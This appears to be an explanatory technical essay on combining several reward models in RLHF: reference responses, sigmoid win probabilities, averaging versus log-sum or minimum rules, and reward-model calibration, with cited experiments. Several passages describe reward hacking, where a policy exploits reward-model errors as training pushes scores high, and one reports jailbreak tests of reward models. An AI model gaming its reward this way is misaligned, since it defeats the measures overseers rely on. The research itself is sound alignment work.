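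Evaluation of language models has a similar problem, with more evidence about it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models on 750 prompts. An AI judge compared each model's responses with those of one fixed model, called the anchor, and each model served as the anchor in turn. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the rest. The ranking with o3 as the anchor had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from a full round-robin, where 1 would mean the same order. A weak anchor, Llama 4 Maverick, did about as badly at 0.83, and the mid-level Gemma 3 27B reached 0.96. The judge gave coarse verdicts such as "slight win", which preserved less information from lopsided comparisons than win probabilities would. The study also only ranked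 finished models, but a policy learning from comparisons also needs opponents that some responses beat and others don't.

### How the reference acts as a weight

In an average over n dimensions, raising a dimension's score by one point adds about p(1 − p)/n to the reward, where p is the policy's probability of beating the reference on that dimension. If the policy wins half its comparisons on accuracy and 95 per cent on clarity, an extra point of accuracy adds about five times as much reward as an extra point of clarity. A clarity reference that is easy to beat therefore leaves clarity with little influence on the reward, even if the configuration gives both dimensions equal weight.

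The effect can be strong enough to change which response wins. Keep R's accuracy score as the accuracy reference and vary only the clarity reference:

| Reference's clarity score | P's lead on clarity | Q's lead on accuracy | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.862 |
| 5 (response R) | 0.251 | 0.421 | 0.646 | 0.731 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.425 |

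With a clarity reference of 8, the response with the mistake again gets the higher reward. A clarity reference of 5.9, less than one point above R's, is enough to cause this. Win probabilities therefore put the correct response first in the earlier result partly because the choice of R was convenient.

Wang and colleagues use this effect on purpose. They see no clear meaning in weighting the terms of their log-sum reward, so they add them unweighted and adjust the references. A lower reference for one dimension makes its term saturate sooner, so more of the training goes toward improving the other. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness by reinforcement learning, the best weighted sum of raw scores had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile and kept the harmlessness reference at the median. Both are below the 85th percentile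 they used for helpfulness alone, because they reason that a policy that has to improve two qualities at once is less likely to saturate either reward too early. They add that these settings are probably not the best.

Adjusting the references has a less predictable effect when the plain win probabilities are averaged. In the log-sum, a harder reference always gives its dimension more influence, up to that of the raw score. In the average, a harder reference increases the dimension's influence only until the policy wins about half its comparisons, then reduces it. This influence also differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the policy improves. A team that wants accuracy to count twice as much as clarity would do better to take a weighted average and use the references only to keep both dimensions in the range where win probability changes quickly with the score.

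### One reference for all dimensions, or one for each

So far every reward model has scored the same reference response, but the formula doesn't require this. Wang and colleagues' result for several dimensions gives each dimension its own reference, so a response is "good" if it beats the helpfulness reference on helpfulness and the harmlessness reference on harmlessness.

Using a separate reference for each quality is clearly better when one response is extreme on some quality. If a refusal were the reference for both qualities, two real answers might score 6 and 8 points above it on helpfulness. Their win probabilities would be 0.998 and 0.9997, so the policy would gain almost nothing by writing the better one.

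For ordinary samples from the starting model, sharing one response across all the reward models takes less compute than generating one for each, and does little harm. The average reward over many draws is the same either way, because each term depends only on how its own reward model scores the starting model's responses. Sharing does make the reward vary more between draws, because a sample that scores well with every reward model lowers all the win probabilities together.

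Choosing a separate percentile for each reward can set a harder target than either percentile suggests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the starting model's more helpful responses tended to be less harmless, so a response at the 75th percentile for helpfulness and the median for harmlessness may be rare. The policy then has to meet two standards that the starting model seldom met in one response, which may be what the team wants.

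### One sample, several samples, or their mean

A single sample can be unusually good or bad. If the starting model's clarity scores for the moon question mostly lie between 4 and 6, Q's win probability on clarity can be anything from 0.881 to 0.500, depending on which response is sampled. When all responses to a prompt are compared with the same reference, their order on each dimension doesn't change, and the noise affects only how much the dimension counts. Sampling a new reference for each response is worse, because a poor response can then get a higher reward than a better one if its reference is weaker. In their GRPO runs, Fu and colleagues draw the references once per prompt and use them for the whole group.

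More samples reduce the noise, and they can be combined in two ways. Fu and colleagues average the win probabilities. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead average the reference scores and subtract this mean from the policy response's score. The result, which they call a contrastive reward, has no upper limit because it isn't passed through a sigmoid.

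Suppose five references for the moon question have clarity scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and −15, the last because the sample turned into gibberish. Their mean is 1. The table also includes a mixture of the two methods, which subtracts the mean and then applies the sigmoid:

| Reward | P | Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus mean reference score | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sigmoid of that gap | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.006 |
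| Average of five win probabilities | 0.986 | 0.785 | 0.201 |

The gibberish sample doesn't affect the contrastive reward's comparison of P with Q, because it lowers the baseline equally for both. It ruins the mixture's comparison, because it pushes both responses onto the flat part of the curve, where their scores barely differ. In the average of win probabilities, P and Q both easily beat the gibberish, but their win probabilities against the other four samples still differ.

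The last two rows also mean different things. The average of the win probabilities, about 0.78, is the chance that a judge would prefer Q on clarity to a reference picked at random from the five. The 0.993 is the chance that Q would beat a hypothetical response with the references' average score.

Fu and colleagues use ten references per prompt by default. For their roughly 33,000 training prompts, that means generating about 330,000 extra responses, while PPO itself needs one policy response per prompt in each pass through the data. Each reward model must also score every reference. If the references stay fixed, a team can generate and score them in advance. Shen and colleagues do this so that the sampling doesn't slow training.

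The amount of computation grows faster with reward models that only compare responses. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses, write an analysis and name the better one. The method rewards a response by the number of reference responses it beats. With 8 policy responses and 16 references for a prompt, this takes 128 written comparisons, while a reward model that scores each response separately would compute only 24 scores.

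### What happened when researchers removed the reference

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid performed the same as raw scores, as expected, since the subtraction doesn't change the ideal policy. The log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero did worse than raw scores. The prompt shift can make zero far too low a standard for one prompt and far too high for another.

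Fu and colleagues found the same with the plain sigmoid. When they trained the small language model Gemma2-2B with PPO, σ(r) gave much worse results than σ(gap), even when the gap was computed from a single reference. Centred versions of other S-shaped curves also beat the uncentred ones.

Shen and colleagues, however, report that subtraction alone helps. They trained Llama 7B on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and compared its responses with those of ordinary PPO on 500 prompts. Their model won on 54.4 per cent of prompts when judged by UltraRM, an independent reward model, and on 77.2 per cent when judged by a second, PairRM, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Subtracting a baseline can make PPO's updates less noisy, which could produce a real improvement without changing the ideal policy. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction, because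 they also multiplied the contrastive reward by a running factor to bring it back to the size of the original reward. If raw scores average 8 and gaps average 2, this quadruples every difference between responses relative to the KL penalty.

The evidence on the number of references is also mixed. Fu and colleagues varied it from one to ten and got similar training curves. With 256 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so their experiment could have missed a small benefit. In the UltraRM comparison by Shen and colleagues, the win rate against PPO was 49.2 per cent with one sample, 52.4 with three and 54.4 with five. These differences are small for 500 prompts, but they go in the expected direction, and Shen and colleagues attribute them to the noise of single samples. The sigmoid may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because an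 outlying reference can change a raw gap by any amount but can't change a win probability by more than 1.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that 8 or 16 references were enough for a substantial gain, while 256 gave no further improvement or slightly worse results. They suspect that a set that large contains many near-duplicates. Using several references matters more for their method than for the sigmoid, because a count of wins against one reference can only be 0 or 1, while a single win probability can already separate a narrow win from a clear one.

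### When the policy outgrows its reference

A reference sampled from the starting model gets easier to beat as the policy improves. At the start of training, the typical score gap between a response and the reference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Once the typical gap reaches 3, the win probability is 0.953 and the slope has dropped from 0.25 to 0.045. If clarity improves faster than accuracy, clarity loses influence first and training shifts towards accuracy, which is often welcome. If both scores are far above the reference's, different responses get nearly the same reward, while the KL penalty is no weaker.

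Fu and colleagues regard this flattening as an advantage because they found that reward hacking tends to begin at very high scores. Replacing the reference with a better one would let the policy start raising its score again, but it would also remove this protection against reward hacking. Shen and colleagues propose, as future work, updating the reference gradually by using the policy from each round of training to supply the baseline responses for the next.

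Some methods take the reference from the current policy, so it changes during training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a common way to use generative reward models, in which the reward is the probability that a response beats the one the current policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token. They propose two alternatives. One counts a response's wins against the other responses in its group, which also come from the current policy. The other counts its wins against samples from a fixed model. They argue that this second method is more stable because the reference doesn't change with the policy.

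Their results support this argument only weakly. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with a baseline's, the fixed references led to a win rate of 39.4 per cent and the group comparison to 38.7 when the reward model had 8 billion parameters. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the group comparison did better, at 36.4 per cent against 35.8. The method with the single renewed reference reached only 35.8 per cent with the larger reward model and 32.4 with the smaller one, but it also used the reward model's stated probability instead of counting wins, so the reference may not be the cause of its lower win rates.

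When a policy competes with itself, the team also can't use the average reward to track its progress. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so if every pair has a winner, there are always 28 wins and the average reward stays the same throughout training.

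## Averaging the probabilities, multiplying them, or taking the lowest

In the moon example, with R as the reference, Q has a higher average win probability than P (0.731 versus 0.646). Multiplying the two probabilities or taking the lower one also puts Q first. But the three rules reward different behaviour, and they rank some other responses differently.

### What the average measures

Suppose one judge compares Q with R on clarity and another compares them on accuracy. Let W₁ be 1 if Q wins on clarity and 0 if it loses, and let W₂ be the same for accuracy. The share of dimensions on which Q wins is (W₁ + W₂)/2, and its expected value is (0.731 + 0.731)/2 = 0.731. The averaged reward is therefore the expected share of dimensions on which the response beats the reference. It is also the chance that the response wins if a judge compares the two on a single dimension drawn at random.

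This holds whether or not the two verdicts are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the judges decide independently, Q wins on both dimensions 53.4 per cent of the time, on exactly one 39.3 per cent, and on neither 7.2 per cent. The expected share of dimensions won is 0.534 + 0.393/2, or 0.731. If the judges always agree, Q wins on both 73.1 per cent of the time and on neither 26.9 per cent, and the expected share is again 0.731. The average therefore can't show how often a response wins on every dimension.

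Averaging win probabilities is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a version for paired comparisons, where an option's count is the average probability that judges prefer it to the other options. They prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward model trained on mixed judgements ranks responses by this count, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. The judgements may be mixed because annotators have different tastes, or because they compared some pairs on clarity and others on accuracy, without labels showing which.

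If half the comparisons concern clarity and half concern accuracy, the chance that one response beats another in the pooled data is the mean of its chances on the two qualities. Averaging this chance over all the rivals gives the Borda count, and averaging it over the sampled references gives the averaged reward. With a single reference, the averaged reward is a Borda count with one opponent. The advantage of separate reward models is that a team can weight the qualities, give each its own reference, and see which one a response is losing on.

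The Borda count depends on how often an option wins, not on how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and mildly prefer responses that leave out a grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the low-income students. Responses that leave it out win more comparisons, so the reward model learns to give the information a low score. The averaged reward has the same weakness, because an error that could ruin someone's health lowers the average of two probabilities by at most 0.5.

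The Borda count also depends on which rivals are in the pool. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how a candidate set with many near-copies of one answer can distort a learned reward. The moon example has the same problem when there are several references. With R and a second reference that is equally accurate but has a clarity score of 8, P's averaged reward is 0.583 and Q's is 0.578. Adding a near-copy of R puts Q ahead, 0.629 to 0.604. Near-copies are a bigger problem when a person picks the references by hand, because their number is then arbitrary. In random samples from the starting model, their number reflects how often the model gives such an answer, so the result estimates the win rate against that model.

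Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested such pooling in practice. They trained reward models on public dialogues in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a language model into a harmful response. The model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4 per cent of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the model trained on both judged helpfulness nearly as well as the helpfulness model, with 68.2 per cent of pairs correct against 72.6. Their explanation is that a jailbroken response is often very helpful in the narrow sense, which can outweigh the harm when one model aggregates the two.

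### Requiring a win on every dimension

In their work on transforming rewards, Wang and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a response good only if it beats the reference on every dimension. They want the policy to respond as the starting model does when its response is good. In the picture of judges filtering copies of a response, each copy now goes to one judge per dimension and survives only if all of them approve.

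If the verdicts are independent, the chance of surviving is the product of the win probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the argument that led to log σ(gap) for one reward model gives, for n of them,

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref,i)),

where y_ref,i is the reference for dimension i. This is the log-sum reward, and Wang and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 2. On top of the assumptions behind the result for one reward model, it requires the verdicts on a given response to a given prompt to be independent of each other.

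In the moon example, the product is 0.304 for P and 0.534 for Q. With γ = 1, training on the log-sum would ideally multiply the odds of Q against P by 0.534/0.304, or about 1.76. Training on the average would multiply them by exp(0.731 − 0.646), or about 1.09. Part of this difference comes from dividing by n, which a smaller γ would offset.

The independence assumption only concerns verdicts on the same response, so it can hold even if more helpful responses are more harmful on average. It fails if one judge gives both verdicts and is more willing to believe a well-written explanation. It also fails if a prompt is ambiguous and judges who read it one way find the response both clear and accurate, while the rest find it neither.

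The separate win probabilities only set bounds on the probability of winning on every dimension. That probability is at most the lowest win probability and at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of losing on each dimension. It equals the lower bound when no two losses ever coincide.

| Win probabilities | Least possible chance of winning both | If independent | Greatest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
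| P: 0.982 and 0.310 | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| Q: 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.534 | 0.731 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.480 | 0.548 | 0.740 |

Q ranks above P however the verdicts are related, because Q's worst case is better than P's best case. For the last two rows, the order depends on how the verdicts are related.

Each of the three rules corresponds to one column. The least possible chance of winning on every dimension is n times the average win probability, minus (n − 1), so ranking responses by their average is the same as ranking them by this guaranteed minimum. This holds only while the average exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten dimensions. Below that, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Ranking by the log-sum matches the middle column, and ranking by the lowest win probability matches the last.

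A more practical danger is that two reward models may measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the team adds a readability model that always agrees with the clarity model. P's average rises to 0.758 while Q's stays at 0.731, so P wins despite its mistake. The average is still the expected share of dimensions won, but two of the three dimensions are now the same quality. Q still wins under the log-sum, but its lead shrinks from a factor of 1.76 to 1.31. With a third copy of the clarity model, P would win under the log-sum too. Of the three rules, only taking the lowest win probability is unaffected by duplicates.

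### Where the rules disagree

Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both dimensions with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. The first response has odds of 9:1 on each dimension, and the second has odds of 9:11 and 99:1, so the odds multiply to 81 for both. On each dimension, the raw score minus the reference's score is the logarithm of the odds, so the two responses tie exactly when their raw scores are summed.

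| Win probabilities | Sum of score gaps | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.720 | 0.446 | 0.45 |
| 0.74 and 0.74 | 2.09 | 0.740 | 0.548 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 and 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.745 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

In the first row, with γ = 1, the log-sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response against its rival by about 1.8. The balanced response also has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.72. The example is therefore evidence against raw sums, but it doesn't help in choosing between the other rules.

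In the last two rows, the average is slightly higher for the response that is almost certain to win on one dimension and level with the reference on the other, while the product and the minimum are higher for the balanced response. The average stays the same when one dimension gains a percentage point and the other loses one, whatever the starting probabilities, whereas the product depends on proportional changes, so halving one win probability cancels doubling the other. For a single reward model, the choice between σ(gap) and log σ(gap) did not affect which response was best, only how strongly training would favour it. With two dimensions, the choice can change which response is best, and further training will not remove the disagreement.

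With averaging, a gain in one probability offsets an equal loss in another, however large the loss. A response certain to beat the reference on clarity and certain to lose on accuracy gets 0.5, the same as the reference. A policy that starts level with the reference on both could therefore abandon accuracy entirely and keep the same score by making clarity a certain win.

The average also gives little incentive to improve accuracy once it is far below the reference. When the accuracy score is five points below the reference, the win probability σ is 0.0067 and its slope is about 0.007, while the slope of log σ is 0.99. Raising the accuracy gap from −5 to −4 adds 0.011 to the win probability for accuracy, whereas raising the clarity gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the one for clarity. The clarity improvement therefore raises the average about twenty times as much. In the log-sum, the accuracy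 improvement adds 0.99 and the clarity improvement adds 0.38.

The log-sum's unlimited penalty is harmful when a reward model is wrong. Suppose an accuracy model mistakenly scores a good response eight points below the reference. The response's log-sum is then 7.3 lower than if the model had scored it level with the reference. Each other dimension can add at most 0.69 by going from level to a certain win, so it would take eleven such dimensions to offset this error. The same error would lower the average probability over ten dimensions by only 0.05. I expect this robustness to be the best argument for averaging when there are many reward models of uneven quality.

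Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, as a compromise. It ranks responses exactly as the log-sum does but always lies between 0 and 1. For a response five points below the reference on accuracy and with a win probability of 0.731 on clarity, its slope with respect to the accuracy score is about 0.035, between those of the average over the two dimensions (about 0.003) and the log-sum (0.99).

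### The lowest win probability, and weights

A team can reward each response by its lowest win probability. This doesn't work with raw scores, because a prompt shift could change which score is lowest. The drawback of taking the minimum is that a response is rewarded only for improving on its weakest dimension. A response that wins 74 per cent of the time on every dimension gets the same reward as one that wins 74 per cent on accuracy and 99 per cent on clarity.

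Taking the lowest probability does not fix the flat curve. If accuracy is five points below its reference, the minimum is its probability, but raising the accuracy score by one point still adds only 0.011. Taking the minimum of the score gaps, or of log σ(gap), ranks responses the same way and has a slope close to 1 when the gap is very negative.

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the weighted power means. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write it for positive rewards r₁ to rₙ and weights αᵢ that add up to 1 as

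(Σᵢ αᵢ rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

Setting p = 1 gives the weighted average. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the weighted geometric mean, and as p goes to −∞ it approaches the minimum. Xiong and Singh take this family from social choice theory, where it follows from a few axioms such as monotonicity and symmetry. They object that with the usual p = 1, the language model may favour one objective at the expense of another. Between (0.99, 0.50) and (0.74, 0.74), the balanced response already wins at p = 0.87, so a slight move away from plain averaging is enough. The formula needs positive inputs, so it works with win probabilities but often not with raw scores.

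With a linear rule, a team can combine separately trained policies in different proportions without retraining. Xiong and Singh describe this advantage for weighted sums of rewards. If each policy πᵢ is ideal for one reward alone, with the same γ, then the ideal policy for the sum with weights αᵢ is proportional to Πᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^αᵢ. The same algebra works when each reward is a win probability, so a team could train one policy for clarity and one for accuracy, and combine them afterwards. No other p gives such a simple formula.

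The weights in the average are easy to interpret as the chances of drawing each dimension. If two thirds of users care about accuracy and one third about clarity, an average with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives the chance of pleasing a random user. In the moon example, clarity would need a weight above 0.63 for P to win. Xiong and Singh suggest estimating weights from how often people mention each objective when they explain a preference, which fits this interpretation well.

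A weight in the log-sum acts as an exponent on a win probability. Giving accuracy a weight of 2 squares its win probability, which is the chance that two independent judges would both approve the response's accuracy. Fractional weights are also exponents, but they are harder to picture. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weights and adjust the references instead.

The choice of rule depends mainly on whether strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. It usually can for tone, concision and formatting, so it is sensible to average their win probabilities. But a clear medical answer is useless if it gives the wrong dose, so accuracy belongs in a product or a minimum. One reward can combine both approaches, for instance by multiplying the average win probability on the stylistic qualities by the win probability on accuracy.

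None of these rules resolves a direct conflict between equally weighted dimensions. If one response to a harmful request complies and another only refuses, and their win probabilities on helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98), all three rules score them equally. The log-sum therefore penalizes the useless refusal as heavily as the dangerous answer. A third response that declines and offers safe help, with perhaps (0.45, 0.90), would score higher under all three rules, but if the policy never produces one, only unequal weights or different references can break the tie.

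Researchers can also make a reward model cautious when nobody recorded which dimension each comparison was about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that return a distribution of possible scores for each response, which is wide when some annotators rate the response highly and others reject it. They then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which is similar to taking the lowest verdict. In one version, the share of jailbreaks where the harmful response ranked first fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. In a second version, which assumes normal distributions, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent and accuracy fell from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent. They measured only the reward models' rankings and did not train a policy on them.

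### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sum by training a language model to be both helpful and harmless. They used Anthropic's public dialogues, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained the reward models on half of each dataset and used the other half for the alignment step. The two reward models were copies of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data.

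The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, w times helpfulness plus (1 − w) times harmlessness. They tried nine values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the ones that did best on their evaluation, which makes the comparison fair to the baseline.

They compared the rewards in best-of-k sampling and PPO. In best-of-k sampling, the starting model writes k responses to a prompt, with k up to 191, and the program returns the one with the highest combined reward. This involves no training, so the result depends only on how a reward ranks the candidates. The best baseline weight here was 0.5, and the log-sum used the starting model's median score on each dimension as the reference. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties, with the references described earlier. All the PPO prompts came from the helpfulness data, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that the two aims conflict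 and had needed a larger proportion of helpfulness prompts.

The log-sum needed smaller KL coefficients (about 0.014 to 0.11) than the baseline with w = 0.6 (0.07 to 0.19) to move the policy equally far from the starting model. This is expected of a reward that levels off, since the policy gains little more reward by moving further once it beats both references.

For the evaluation, a much larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the responses. A response counted as a win if it exceeded the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A random response from the starting model would win a quarter of the time if the two scores were unrelated, but it won less often because they were negatively related.

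Wang and colleagues found that the log-sum improved on the starting model more than the baseline did, in both best-of-k sampling and PPO. It led even in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model, where reward hacking should be slight, and they attribute this part of the gain to favoring responses that have both qualities. In runs that moved far from the starting model, the baseline's results got worse while its reward kept rising, and the log-sum's lead grew much larger.

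At k = 191 for sampling and a KL divergence of about 14 for PPO, a response's two scores tended to be similar under the log-sum, while one was often much higher than the other under the weighted sum of raw scores. The policy trained on the weighted sum pushed harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited errors in the helpfulness model more heavily to keep that score up. The weighted sum therefore made reward hacking worse than it was with either reward model alone.

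The best-of-k result is the clearest evidence that the log-sum ranks responses better for this purpose, because training difficulties cannot explain it. But the purpose itself favours the log-sum, since a win required exceeding both medians, which is close to the definition of a good response that the log-sum was derived from. A team willing to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness might have rated the baseline higher. The evaluating model was also trained on the same preference data as the two reward models, so it may share some of their errors, and an error that all three share would not show up as reward hacking.

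The experiment did not test averaging the win probabilities. Averaging would also have stopped the policy from gaining much by pushing harmlessness ever higher, so it might have achieved some of the same improvement. It would have done less for responses far below the median on one dimension.

### Evidence on averaging itself

A literature search found no experiment that trains a language model on the plain average of win probabilities from separate preference reward models and compares the result with training on the log-sum or the minimum. Two systems from 2026 use similar components but combine them differently.

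In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three Bradley-Terry reward models for Chinese legal writing, covering style, the legal elements of a case, and the chain of reasoning. To score everything with one model, they summed the changes training had made to the three models' parameters. This avoids running three networks, but it combines the dimensions before scoring, so there are no separate probabilities to average. On a test of style, the merged model chose correctly in 69.75 per cent of cases, compared with 81.75 per cent for the dedicated style model. On legal elements, the two kinds of model were nearly equal, with average scores of 65.77 and 66.32.

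*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on a judge model that compares each response with a reference under a rubric of nine attributes. The judge returns one of five verdicts, which are mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. The reward has the same range as an averaged win probability, but the judge combines the nine attributes itself and returns only the overall verdict.

The closest comparison of combination rules comes from chemistry. Gao and colleagues trained language models to edit a molecule so that some of its properties improve by a set margin and others stay within a set band. The values of these properties, such as toxicity or the ability to enter the brain, come from prediction software instead of preference reward models. For a property that should rise, the rescaled reward is σ(a(v − T)), where v is the predicted value, T is the target and a is larger for properties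 with a smaller margin. T takes the place of the reference response's score, and a sets the scale, which for a win probability would come from the reward model.

The comparison of the rules covered five tasks with three or four properties each, starting from a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. An edit succeeded only if every property met its condition. Similarity measures how much of the original molecule's structure survives, and a score of 1 means no measured change.

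| Training reward | Successful edits with GRPO | Similarity | Successful edits with separate normalisation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 0.58 | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 0.35 | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean, or soft minimum | 39.7% | 0.58 | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| The same, with the sigmoid | 48.9% | 0.59 | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The two columns on the right come from a variant of GRPO that normalises the reward for each property within the group before combining them. Normalised rewards can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean, so Gao and colleagues used −log Σᵢ exp(−Aᵢ), where Aᵢ is the normalised reward for property i. This soft minimum gives most weight to the property with the lowest normalised reward.

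Plain averaging left the model worse than before training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the policy improving the easy properties while sacrificing the rest. They argue that maximising an average over competing properties drives the solution to an extreme. That is true only if the boundary of achievable combinations curves inwards, so that a compromise gives up more on one property than it gains on the other. If the boundary curves outwards, the average also has a balanced optimum.

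The table has no row for an average of sigmoid-scaled properties, which would be the direct test of the averaged reward. With ordinary GRPO, the average may have failed because the raw properties had different ranges. That explanation is less likely for the variant with separate normalisation, which puts the properties on a similar scale before averaging them, yet the average did even worse there. But normalised rewards don't level off as win probabilities do, and in a group of four responses the normalisation can turn trivial differences into large ones. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, success required a response to satisfy every property at once, which an average isn't designed to maximise.

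## When the win probabilities are wrong

A single reward model mostly needs to put responses in the right order, but rules that combine win probabilities also depend on how large those probabilities are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model can distort the true reward by any increasing function and still identify the best response. But when scores on two dimensions are averaged, distorting the scores on one of them can change which response has the higher average.

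A team that averages win probabilities needs calibrated reward models. A reward model is calibrated if judges prefer the first response in 70 per cent of the pairs where the model gives that response a 0.7 probability of winning, and likewise for every other probability.

### Measuring calibration

Checking this takes preference pairs that played no part in training. The team scores both responses in each pair, groups the pairs by predicted probability, and compares each group's average prediction with the share of pairs that went that way. Here is an invented accuracy model with 1,000 such pairs, listing the higher-scoring response first:

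| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted win probability | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.881 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.982 | 0.880 |

The model is overconfident in every row. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each group's error by the group's share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |observed_b − predicted_b|.

This gives 0.4 · 0.106 + 0.4 · 0.156 + 0.2 · 0.102, or about 0.125. The model also ranks 71.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, and halving or doubling all its scores would not change that figure.

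Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the first response's observed win rate would be 100 per cent in every group, even where the model predicts 0.2. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders.

A reward model can also have a low ECE and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model can get a perfect ECE by always predicting the overall average. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is 0.5, so a reward model that gave every response the same score would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reveals this problem. Lower is better, and the constant prediction scores 0.25, while the overconfident model above scores 0.211.

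Grouping can hide errors too. Suppose a clarity model predicts 0.7 for pairs about science and pairs about cooking, but the true rates are 0.6 for science and 0.8 for cooking. If the two kinds are equally common, the errors cancel and the model looks calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of rain forecasts that are right on average but wrong in each season. The result also depends on how many groups the team uses.

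### What researchers have measured

*RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. Calibration errors stayed below 0.1 for reward models built from the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* had already excluded training settings with an error above 0.05 on validation data, so a team that never checks calibration could easily get larger errors. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and its more confident predictions were slightly too confident.

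Thies and colleagues tested openly available reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect, so a team can't infer a model's calibration from its place on a leaderboard. The link was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They attribute this to the fact that one small slip ruins an answer to a mathematics problem, which makes confidence a poorer guide. However, the formula in the paper's appendix divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms and need to be exponentiated first. If the code follows the formula as printed, the reported calibration errors are hard to interpret.

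Preference labels can also include more information about how people's preferences are divided. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes judge models fine-tuned to match distributions of preferences. On 900 prompts comparing two versions of Google's Gemma model, the judges' predicted win rates were closer to the win rates from human votes.

### Why the sigmoid guarantees nothing

A sigmoid turns any score gap into a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not match how often judges prefer the response. Training tends to keep widening the score gaps after a network ranks its training pairs correctly, which makes the probabilities too extreme. The choice of loss can have a similar effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested a loss that counts a strong preference up to three times as heavily as a slight one, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences. If 60 annotators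 strongly prefer one response and 40 slightly prefer the other, the weighted votes are 180 to 40, so the model learns a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.60.

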